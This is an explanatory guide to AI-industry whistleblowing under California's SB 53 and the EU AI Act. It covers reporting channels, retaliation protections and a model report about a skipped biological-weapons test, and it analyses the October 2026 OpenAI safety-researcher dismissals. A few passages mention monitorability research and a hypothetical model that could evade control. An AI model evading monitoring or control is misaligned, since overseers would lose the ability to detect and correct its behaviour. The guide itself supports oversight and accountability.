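The OES portal accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

An employee who reports on her own behalf presumably counts as a member of the public. OES "may" review reports from the public but does not have to, so it could lawfully leave hers unread.

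The portal is for reporting critical safety incidents, so it is no use to the evaluator, who knows only of a skipped test. An employee who knows of an incident that the company has hidden can report both the incident and the company's failure to notify OES within 15 days. Reporting the failure matters more for her protection, because section 1107.1 does not list OES among the protected recipients, and section 1102.5 covers reports to any state agency only if they report violations. She should therefore state explicitly that she believes the company has broken the reporting rule, and tell the Attorney General too.

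### Going inside first

The California Legislature also required large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

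The evaluator's best reason to report internally is that the release is two days away. The AI Office may take seven working days to confirm receipt of her report, and the hotline has no deadline. A colleague with the power to delay the release could order the test that afternoon. That colleague may also know that another team has already run it, in which case nobody needs to involve a regulator. If the company releases the model anyway, her message will show that it knew about the missing test.

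The main risk is exposure. If a supervisor later asks about the test, the company will first suspect whoever complained about it. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous internal report, especially if only covered employees can use the system, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. The exclusion of accused officers would not help the evaluator much either, because the manager she is accusing may be neither an officer nor a director, and SB 53 does not expressly stop the company from showing him her report or asking him to respond to it.

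The institute points out that an employee may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for the belief. Someone with only a sincere hunch can therefore use the process correctly, lose her anonymity and have no protection under that section.

SB 53 does not specify what makes an internal process reasonable. Before using one, an employee should find out who reads the reports. They may go to the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to the head of the product team, who may be the person the employee is complaining about.

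Reporting internally first makes most sense when the problem looks like a mistake, many people know about it, and someone can still fix it. It makes least sense when senior people made the decision deliberately, when only a few people know about it, or when those involved could delete the evidence. In those cases an employee should go to the regulator first, and may choose never to report internally.

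### What makes a report usable

The reporter does not have to prove a breach. But an official who receives her report has to decide whether to open an investigation and what to ask for, and probably knows nothing about how the company releases its models. The report should give that official:

- the rule, meaning the article or section of the law and, for a broken safety framework, the exact clause and the version in force on the day;
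- the dates on which things happened and on which the reporter learned of them;
- the name of the model and of any system that holds records, such as the release checklist or the logs of test runs;
- the people who can confirm the facts, by role if a name would give too much away;
- the documents that exist and where the company keeps them, whether or not the reporter has copies;
- a clear separation between what she saw, what someone told her and what she has concluded.

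The version of the framework matters because companies revise their frameworks. A large frontier developer has 30 days to publish a material change, so it may already be using a newer version than the one on its website. The reporter should save a copy of the public version and check whether a newer one applied when the test was due.

Separating first-hand knowledge from hearsay helps the investigator and protects the reporter. If a colleague's remark turns out to be false, the investigator can discard it without doubting the rest of the report. The reporter should also say what she does not know and include any innocent explanation she has thought of, because an investigator who discovers that she left one out will trust her less.

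It helps to say in the report how many people had access to each fact. An official who doesn't know that only six people received a certain message might quote it in a first letter to the company, which could help identify the reporter.

### A draft for the skipped test

Suppose the framework requires the test before anyone approves a release, so that the approval itself is the violation. The evaluator might write this to the Attorney General:

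> I am reporting a violation of SB 53 under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. [Company] plans to release [model] on March 11. On March 9 a manager approved the release, although the company had apparently not run its biological-weapons test. Section 4.2 of the company's safety framework, in the version published on January 15, requires staff to complete this test before anyone approves a release. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires the company to comply with its framework. According to an internal summary, training the model took more than 10^26 operations. On March 9 I myself saw the release checklist, which showed the test as "not started", and the manager's message telling the team to go ahead without it. A colleague told me that another project had occupied the test machines all week. I do not know whether an outside evaluator ran the test, but I would expect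 the checklist to show it. The checklist keeps a history of every change, and the company's computing logs should show whether the test ran between February 20, when training ended, and March 9. The head of evaluations and the release manager can both confirm what happened. About forty people can open the checklist, but only six received the manager's message, so please do not quote or mention the message when you contact the company. I have attached no internal documents. You can reach me through my lawyer, [name].

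The manager's message is the strongest evidence in this report, but it also poses the most danger to the employee who wrote the report. She mentions it because it shows that the omission was deliberate, though the checklist and the logs would be enough to show that nobody ran the test. If only two people had received the message, she might do better to leave it out, since mentioning it could identify her.

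To adapt the report for the AI Office, she would replace the references to California law with Article 55 of the AI Act, describe the omission as a failure to assess a systemic risk, and add that the company offers the model in the EU. She could also leave out the lawyer and answer questions through the inbox. If the company later published a statement that it had completed the test, she should send a second report.

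### Mistakes that expose the reporter or create liability

An employer may record what happens on its laptops, phones, accounts and office network, so using them to file a report can identify a whistleblower even before the report is read. Encryption hides the contents of a report on its way to the AI Office, but a company that monitors its network may still see that someone's laptop contacted the whistleblower tool. A whistleblower is safer using her own device and connection, away from work. Staff of AI companies who polish a draft with their employer's chatbot may also leave a copy on the employer's servers.

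Searching for evidence can also identify a reporter. An evaluator who opens the release checklist in the normal course of her work won't stand out in the access logs, but she may if she opens forty files from other teams on the evening before she reports. A file may also contain the name of the person who exported it, and a company can give each recipient a slightly different version of a sensitive memo to trace leaks. Describing a document and where to find it is often safer than attaching it, and a supervisor with investigative powers can then demand the original.

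Taking too much material can also create legal trouble, partly because it makes it easier for an employer to argue theft. Smith (2026), a California employment lawyer, notes that section 1102.5 does not override attorney-client privilege or genuine trade secrets. A memo in which the company's lawyers discuss whether the framework required the test might be excellent evidence, but the evaluator should not copy or send it without legal advice. She does not need model weights, source code or the full set of biological test questions, and copying any of them would help her employer accuse her of theft.

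AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before filing and can refer them to lawyers who work without charge, even if they want to stay anonymous. An employee should have her own lawyer, since the company's lawyers represent the company. Her lawyer can check whether she is a covered employee, which documents she may safely use, and whether her facts also support a report to a US federal agency, which may have its own procedure. The lawyer can also submit the report and take follow-up questions, so the authority can reach her without learning her name.

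The release is two days away, so she may have time for only one conversation before she has to act. She should use it to settle what she may attach to the report and whether to raise the missing test inside the company, because she cannot undo either step.

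## Protection from retaliation in the European Union

If the company works out that the evaluator reported the missing test, confidentiality no longer helps her. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive prohibits her employer from punishing her for the report. The directive has covered reports about any breach of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

### How the Directive came to cover the AI Act

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, which is one sentence long, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). The Act does not define whom the law protects or what an employer may not do, so an employee has to look in the Directive for both.

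The gap in protection arose because the AI Act took effect in stages. Providers of general-purpose models had to meet their duties from August 2, 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 87, which is meant to protect employees who report violations, is in a different chapter, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, and took effect on the Act's general starting date, August 2, 2026. For just over eight months after the tool opened, an employee could therefore report a company for breaking rules that already bound it, but without Article 87's protection.

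Pingen notes that even then the Directive applied in certain cases involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. An employee who reported in January 2026 that a chatbot was exposing users' private conversations could probably have relied on the privacy rules, but one who reported that nobody had assessed a model's biological risks probably had no protection.

AIWI argued that the Directive covered the whole AI Act from the start, because the Act is a product safety law. The Directive's text makes this difficult to argue, because it covers product safety only under the laws set out in its annex, and the AI Act is not among the six laws that had amended the Directive by the end of 2024. The Act would have to be covered indirectly, through the annex's existing entries on products. In Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch,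 made a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that product safety rules might offer partial protection.

In 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the Act's rules but not Article 87. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before Article 87 was due to apply. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) changes starting dates only for some new prohibitions, for the rules on high-risk systems, and for Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on August 2.

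The Directive does not expressly deal with a person who reported in March 2026 and loses her job over it now. A court might apply the law as it stood when she reported or when her employer dismissed her. She could send the AI Office an update with any new facts, so that she has at least one report from after the law changed.

### Whom the Directive protects, and for what

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers people who learned of a breach through their work. They include:

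- employees, trainees and volunteers;
- self-employed contractors, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors or suppliers;
- shareholders and directors, including non-executive ones;
- former workers, and job applicants who learned of the breach while the company was recruiting them;
- people who help the whistleblower at work, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation there.

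The contractor with the six-month testing job, who has no protection in California, would have it in Paris. The Directive also protects companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. If he belongs to an outside evaluation firm and the AI developer cancels the firm's contract because of his report, the cancellation counts as retaliation against the firm. Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals can count as helpers under the Directive, so charities that advise whistleblowers are not protected in that role.

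To be protected, a whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that her information was true and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. She can still qualify if she was wrong about either. A person who knowingly reports false information is not protected and may face penalties.

The Directive defines "breach" broadly, to include conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. A report can also rest on a reasonable suspicion about a breach that has not happened yet, if it is "very likely to occur". The evaluator, who knows two days before a release that nobody has run the test, can therefore report the coming violation. In California she has to check whether her company "has violated" the law yet.

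An employee still has to point to a breach, and the AI Act exempts much of what happens inside a laboratory. Article 2(8), in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects a report about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Under the reasonable-grounds test, if lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes, an employee who reads it narrowly should not lose her protection because a court later reads it broadly.

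The Directive also leaves in place the rules on classified information and on lawyers' and doctors' professional secrecy.

### Reports to the AI Office

Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, people who report to the relevant EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies qualify for protection on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. This covers reports to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Directive otherwise mostly concerns national authorities. It defines a "competent authority" as a national one, and its rules on how to receive and answer reports bind the member states.

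That provision establishes the whistleblower's protection but not the AI Office's own duties. AIWI says the office voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards that bind national authorities, which no EU-level channel had done before. If its staff missed a deadline, they would break the office's own commitment, but the whistleblower could not confidently rely on the deadline that the Directive sets for national authorities.

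Member states may decide whether their authorities have to accept anonymous reports, but if a person reports anonymously and her employer later identifies her, the Directive protects her as if she had signed her name. She will need evidence that she made the report. A copy of the text and the tool's confirmation of receipt would be enough, provided she keeps them off her work devices.

### What an employer may not do

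The Directive bans threats and attempts at retaliation as well as completed acts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, withheld promotion, poor references, exclusion by colleagues, damage to the person's reputation on social media, industry blacklisting and psychiatric referral. Withholding shares because an employee made a report would presumably count too, since the list includes financial loss.

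A person who reports under the Directive does not violate a secrecy agreement or any other restriction on disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. The same condition applies to disclosing trade secrets. Employment contracts, company policies and arbitration agreements cannot waive these rights, so a promise never to criticise the company, like the one OpenAI used until 2024, could not legally prevent a former employee in the EU from making a report.

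The evaluator may send only what is necessary to reveal the breach. She can probably send the release checklist, because it shows that nobody ran the test. She would struggle to justify sending the biological test questions, which are dangerous in themselves and don't show whether anyone used them. The Directive also protects her from liability for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. This rule covers opening a file she is allowed to read, but may not cover breaking into a manager's account.

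If an employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof largely falls on the employer. She has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove that they had duly justified grounds. This presumption may matter more to her than the length of the list of banned acts, because an employee can rarely prove why a manager dismissed her when the evidence consists of the manager's messages and meetings.

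If an employee in the EU had made a protected report before a dismissal like the disputed ones at OpenAI in October 2026, the company would have to prove that it dismissed her because of how she handled sensitive information. Showing only that she had sent the AI Office documents needed to reveal a breach would not be enough.

The presumption can give less protection to people who report anonymously. Retaliation means harm "prompted by" a report, so an employer has a good defence if it convincingly shows that it did not know about the report. That defence is stronger the better the person's anonymity was preserved.

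Member states must provide for full compensation for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation and, where appropriate, for court orders that protect them while their cases are running. They must also penalise those who retaliate, obstruct a report or bring abusive lawsuits against a whistleblower. Whistleblowers receive no reward for a successful report.

### When going public is protected

The Directive protects disclosure to the press or the public in fewer cases. For example, it protects a person who has already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting inside the company, if nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.

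An employee may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may go public without first reporting to the authority if she reasonably believes that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is itself involved.

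The evaluator would take a much larger risk by calling a newspaper two days before the release than by reporting to the AI Office, because a court would decide whether she was protected only after she had spoken. A pandemic would be irreversible, but she knows only that a test is missing, and its result might have been reassuring. Her case would be stronger if earlier versions of the model had come close to the company's danger threshold, or if the company planned to publish the model's weights, which it could not take back.

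It is also unclear whether three months of silence from the AI Office would entitle her to go public. Article 6(4) treats her report like one to a national authority, which suggests that it would, but the deadline appears in rules for national authorities. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice evidently saw a difficulty. In a statement published with the chapter, they asked for a dedicated AI Office channel that would give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, including response times and the option of public disclosure. A person who thinks she may need the press would be safer sending her report to a national authority as well.

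### National law has to deliver the protection

A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so an employee in Paris who is fired in retaliation sues under French law in a French court, and her protection depends on the strength of that law. The AI Office cannot give her job back, which may be why the European Commission's page for the tool offers anonymity and confidentiality but does not mention retaliation.

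All member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. They add that a 2024 Commission report found that several states needed to improve the range of breaches their laws cover and the protection they give, and that states have often restricted the right to go public. They also expected some states to be late in adding the AI Act. This could be a problem where a national statute lists the EU laws it covers individually and nobody has updated the list.

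Workers normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, but Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies in every member state without a national law. An employee facing an outdated national statute could therefore argue that Article 87 makes the Directive's protections binding on her employer, though the argument would be difficult. The opposing view is that Article 87 only refers to the Directive, so all the Directive's limits still apply. Until a court decides, she should check the national statute before she relies on Article 87.

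Practical arrangements differ considerably between Belgium and Ireland. The Directive requires free advice for whistleblowers but lets each state decide whether to offer financial assistance. According to Koivula and Koch's guide, Belgium's Federal Ombudsman receives reports, while a separate public body, the Federal Institute for Human Rights, offers psychological and technical support, legal assistance and money towards legal costs. In Ireland, a whistleblower can go to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner or to a "prescribed person", a regulator responsible for the subject, but Ireland had not yet named one for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote the guide. Before reporting, people can ask the Commissioner's office whether their disclosure would qualify for protection.

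### What the Code of Practice adds

Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to "promote a healthy risk culture", and two of the Code's example indicators of such a culture relate to whistleblowers. One is that the company informs its workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find. The other is that it does not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks from its models and has reasonable grounds to believe that information.

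This goes further than the Directive in one respect, because it covers risks as well as breaches. The engineer who fears for hospitals even though her company has followed every rule would fit the description.

Its legal force is weak. Providers can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did. Even a signatory could argue that its risk culture is healthy on other evidence, because the Code lists the two items as "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accurately describes informing employees of the policy as something the Code expects of providers, but this expectation does not give employees a right to sue. An employee can tell the AI Office that a signatory punished her for reporting. The office can weigh that when it judges whether the company is keeping to the Code, since a dismissal for reporting would suggest an unhealthy risk culture.

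These terms were not meant to replace the law. The Code's recitals preserve companies' obligations under the Directive and Article 87, and the experts' statement includes whistleblower protection among the legal gaps that others still had to fill.

### The engineer in San Francisco

Many of the people who know most about the leading models work in California for American companies, under American contracts. One of them might report to the AI Office that her employer never assessed a systemic risk, and then be dismissed by the company.

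Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The AI Office can therefore act on a report from a developer's employee even if the developer is based outside the EU, but European law does not necessarily protect the employee from retaliation.

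AIWI warns that some employees have no EU protection from retaliation. This is because, as Koivula and Koch explain, EU law must govern the working relationship. On their reading, the protection covers people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work abroad under an EU employment contract. For example, an engineer sent to San Francisco by a developer's Dublin office on her Irish contract would be protected, but a colleague hired there by the American parent company would not.

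The Directive defines the people it protects by how they learned of a breach, and does not say where they must live or which country's law must govern their contracts. A lawyer could argue that Article 87 of the AI Act therefore protects everyone who reports a breach of the Act, since the Act deliberately binds foreign companies. But the Directive requires each member state to prohibit retaliation in its own law, and a Californian dismissed in California by a Californian company has no obvious connection to the employment law of any member state. Even if a European court ruled in her favour, she might need an American court to enforce the judgment. Probably no member state's law applies to her employer, but that follows from the usual limits of national employment law, not from clear wording in the Directive.

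It is also unclear whether California law would protect her. The AI Office is not among the recipients listed in section 1107.1, so she would have to rely on section 1102.5. Read literally, that section's phrase "a government or law enforcement agency" could include the AI Office, because it does not require the government to be American. But the statute protects only reports about breaches of state or federal law, which suggests that legislators meant the agencies that enforce those laws.

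Her report would also have to meet that restriction on content. A report that the company broke Article 55 of the AI Act alleges a breach of European law only, so section 1102.5 would not cover it even if the AI Office counted as a government agency. If the same omission also broke the company's published safety framework, she can add a sentence describing it as a violation of SB 53 too, which removes the objection about content but not the one about the AI Office's status.

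The employee can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by giving the same facts to California's Attorney General, preferably before writing to the AI Office. The company might still say that it dismissed her for sending confidential documents to a foreign authority, not for reporting to the Attorney General. It is doubtful that the Directive's relief from secrecy agreements would help her in a California court, so she has a further reason to describe documents to the AI Office rather than attach them.

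She may still have good reasons to report to the AI Office. AIWI mentions the office's confidentiality rules, technical expertise and power to enforce the Act. It compares her position to that of people outside the United States who report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2021 gave about a fifth of its whistleblower rewards to people abroad. But a reward can make up for some of the risk of reporting, and the AI Office pays no rewards.

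## Protection from retaliation in California

An employee who reports to California's Attorney General can rely on two statutes if her company punishes her. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects anyone who reports a violation of the law. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, applies only to frontier developers and protects only covered employees, whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It bans certain contracts, lets covered employees sue, and sets the rules of proof for those suits.

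### What section 1107.1 forbids and requires

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee for making a protected report. It also forbids them from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents such a report. Because the ban covers enforcement, it should extend to secrecy agreements signed before the law. A separate subsection bars new contracts that would stop a covered employee from reporting any breach of law covered by Labor Code section 1102.5, whether or not it involves AI.

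Only four kinds of recipient count under section 1107.1:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The last of these covers fewer people than it appears to, because a company lawyer or compliance officer may have authority to investigate a skipped test without being a covered employee. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations made to any employee with that authority. An employee who fears a danger that breaks no law should therefore also report it to her own manager.

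Section 1107.1 bans contract terms only if they prevent reports to these recipients, so it does not stop a company from forbidding its staff to criticise it in public. A lifelong promise of silence like the one in OpenAI's old exit papers would violate the section if it kept a covered employee from writing to the Attorney General, but the section would not prevent the company from enforcing that promise against an employee who gave a newspaper interview.

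Former employees have less certain protection in California than in the EU, because Section 1107.1 refers only to "a covered employee", while the EU's Whistleblower Directive explicitly includes former employees. The Legislature told courts to read SB 53 liberally, which may help someone who reports after resigning, but a person who plans to report and resign is more clearly protected if she reports first. The section also does not define retaliation, so a court would have to decide whether, for example, leaving an engineer out of meetings counts.

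A developer must notify covered employees of these rights, either by posting a notice in its workplaces or by writing to them each year. If it posts a notice, it must also give an equivalent notice to new covered employees and, periodically, to those who work remotely. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million do not apply to a failure to give notice, because they cover only the duties to publish, report, tell the truth and follow a safety framework.

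If an employee wins her lawsuit, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees, but it does not have to. The possibility of this award makes it easier for her to find a lawyer who will wait for payment. The section provides no such award for a company that wins.

A covered employee can also ask a court for an order before the trial. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company violated the section, which is much easier to show than retaliation itself. In deciding on a temporary order, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order normally lasts until a court or agency decides the case, or until a date the judge sets. It cannot stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

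An appeal does not suspend a court's order, so a company told to reinstate an engineer must take her back while it appeals. Otherwise the company could keep her out until the appeal ended, and by then the model she was worried about might have been replaced several times.

### The burden of proof

Suppose the evaluator calls the hotline on March 10 about the missing biological-weapons test. On March 31 the company fires her and says it did so because she copied confidential files to her own laptop.

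She first has to show that her report qualifies. She told the Attorney General, who is on the list, and the release checklist gave her reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its framework.

Next she must prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The report need not have been the main reason, or even an important one. Her evidence might be the three weeks between the call and the dismissal, a good performance review from February, or a message in which her manager complains about people who "run to the state". She also needs some evidence that the people who dismissed her knew or suspected that she had called, which is harder to find if she reported anonymously.

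If she succeeds, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported anything. Proving that she broke the rule on copying files is not enough. If the company only warned three other employees for the same thing, it will have great difficulty proving that it would have dismissed her anyway. If it dismissed all three, it will probably win, even if her manager was also furious about the call.

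This subsection is worded slightly inaccurately. Read literally, it requires the employee to show that an activity "proscribed by this section" contributed to the dismissal, but the section does not proscribe reporting. The intended meaning is still clear enough, because the second half of the sentence refers to activities that the section protects.

Under the EU Directive, a court presumes retaliation once an employee shows that she reported and suffered harm. California also requires her to show that the harm was linked to her report. Once she does, California requires more of the company than the Directive does, because it sets a standard of proof for the company to meet and the Directive does not specify one.

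The Directive also protects a whistleblower from liability for how she obtained her information, unless she committed a crime in obtaining it. SB 53 has no such rule. The company could argue that it dismissed her for copying the files and would have done so even if she had not made a report. She could reply that copying the checklist was part of making the report and therefore not an "independent" reason. The statute does not settle which of them is right.

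Employees outside the safety team have similar remedies when they report a violation. The Institute for Law & AI reads the older sections of the Labor Code as giving them the same shift in the burden of proof and the same access to court orders.

### Who and what the section leaves out

Section 1107.1 never protects a disclosure to the public. A covered employee who waits a year for the Attorney General to act and then calls a journalist has no protection for that call, whereas the Directive would protect her in some circumstances.

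The law also does not protect a disclosure to a private organisation, even one that the developer has hired to test its models. Contractors have no protection as whistleblowers either, and outside evaluators are in much the same position. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, report that legislators cut protections for evaluation organisations from the bill at the last minute. They argue that these organisations are best placed to oversee models because they do not have a developer's conflicts of interest. Yet a developer can use a secrecy agreement to forbid an evaluator from raising a concern with the company's board, a regulator or the public.

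The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53's whistleblower protections, unlike the Directive's, do not extend to family members. Section 1102.5 offers relatives some protection. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member reported a violation of law, but it does not apply when the report concerns a danger that breaks no law. In the Bay Area, both partners in a couple often work in AI, so an employee who reports such a danger may worry more about her husband's job than her own.

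Good faith is enough to use the company's internal channel but not to be protected under section 1107.1, so the company may also miss useful warnings. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely in two test runs may honestly suspect something serious without having reasonable cause to believe it. An internal channel should encourage her to report her suspicion, because the company could look into it early and with little effort.

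SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. An employee on a defence project might lose her protection because of a contract she has never read. A lawyer could advise her on this before she reports to the state.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak studied monitorability, which is how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the research organisation the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni took part in OpenAI's own investigation of the attack and was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

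OpenAI's public explanation has been consistent but short on detail. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Huo reports that OpenAI told NPR that the employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it dismissed them after a "thorough investigation".

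OpenAI denied retaliation, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also shared an internal memo with NPR in which an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The researchers answered on October 8 in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Together with their posts on X, the letter gives a separate account for each of them:

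- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.
- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked with his managers, and coordinated the work with board members and senior executives.
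- Wang says that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she says, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking information to a news site that had written about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them. Their larger complaint is that the dismissals have left former colleagues "afraid to speak", and they ask the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

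Press reports about the evidence differ. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned OpenAI's infrastructure architecture, while the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety group that also examined the Hugging Face attack. This matters to whistleblowers because using a personal phone protects them only if their employer never sees what is on it.

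### How section 1107.1 would apply

The researchers were employees of a large frontier developer, and their work probably made them covered employees. However, section 1107.1 does not protect anything they told METR and Redwood Research, because both are private organisations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects such disclosures and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right. Nolan concludes that, on the facts known in early October, the researchers probably would not qualify for legal protection as whistleblowers.

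That conclusion assumes that the researchers' conversations with outsiders were their only disclosures. Anything they told a manager could change it, because an internal report can qualify. Balesni says that he discussed his work with senior executives and board members, some of whom may count as people with authority over him. He, Korbak or Wang could argue that OpenAI wanted to punish an internal warning and used outside contacts or an email account as a pretext. Their October 8 letter could not be that warning, because they wrote it after losing their jobs.

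They would also have to show what the internal warning was about. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor is probably too vague. They would have a much stronger claim if they had told a manager that a planned release would endanger many people because the model could evade control, or that the company had already broken a particular clause of its safety framework. The researchers describe no such message in their letter. They may have sent one, but they presented the letter as a defence of OpenAI's open culture, not as a legal complaint.

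If one of them did send such a message, he or she would have to prove that it contributed to the dismissal, and the researchers' own accounts may make this harder. Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI objected to their conversations with outside groups. If a court believed that this was the only reason for their dismissal, they would lose under section 1107.1, which does not protect those conversations. They would need evidence that the internal message also contributed, such as hostile replies or an investigation that began soon afterwards. Wang would need similar evidence, since the reason she reports hearing is unrelated to any disclosure.

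OpenAI would only then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed each researcher anyway. The most useful evidence would be the written policies in force at the time, the findings of its investigation, the date the investigation began, and its treatment of other employees who had done similar things. For Korbak, much would depend on whether the rules for dealing with METR were clear when he dealt with it. For Wang, access logs might show whether she opened one sensitive message or many.

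The Signal messages that disappeared could weaken either side's case. OpenAI has the burden of proof at this last stage, and it may be unable to show what the messages contained. But if a clear policy prohibited disappearing messages for company business, OpenAI might not need their contents, because turning on the disappearing-message setting would itself violate the policy. OpenAI would still have to show that it dismisses people for that violation.

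### What followed

On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, why it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a November 13 deadline for a reply.

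Their letter also cites New York Times reporting that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If one of the dismissed researchers gave such a warning, it would help a claim under section 1107.1 far more than any conversation with METR would, because the warning went to people inside the company.

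California's Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI the day before the dismissals became public, but Nolan describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. The Attorney General sued the company in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, neither of which is retaliation.

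### Whether the law deters retaliation

Section 1102.5 caps the civil penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation. The Institute for Law & AI calls this meagre and compares it with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. A company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so the penalty will not deter such a company from dismissing an employee.

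The institute notes that a lawsuit by the employee could be a stronger deterrent. Section 1107.1 does not list damages, but it leaves remedies under other state laws available, and these may be substantial for AI company employees paid largely in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake when he left OpenAI, almost 200 times the maximum penalty. That is still a small sum for a developer with $500 million in revenue, so damages would probably do more to compensate employees than to deter companies.

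A court order is a more serious threat because it could reinstate an employee who knows about the violation while the Attorney General is still investigating. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal messages in which managers discussed the dismissal. A company that did retaliate may fear disclosing those messages more than paying any damages.

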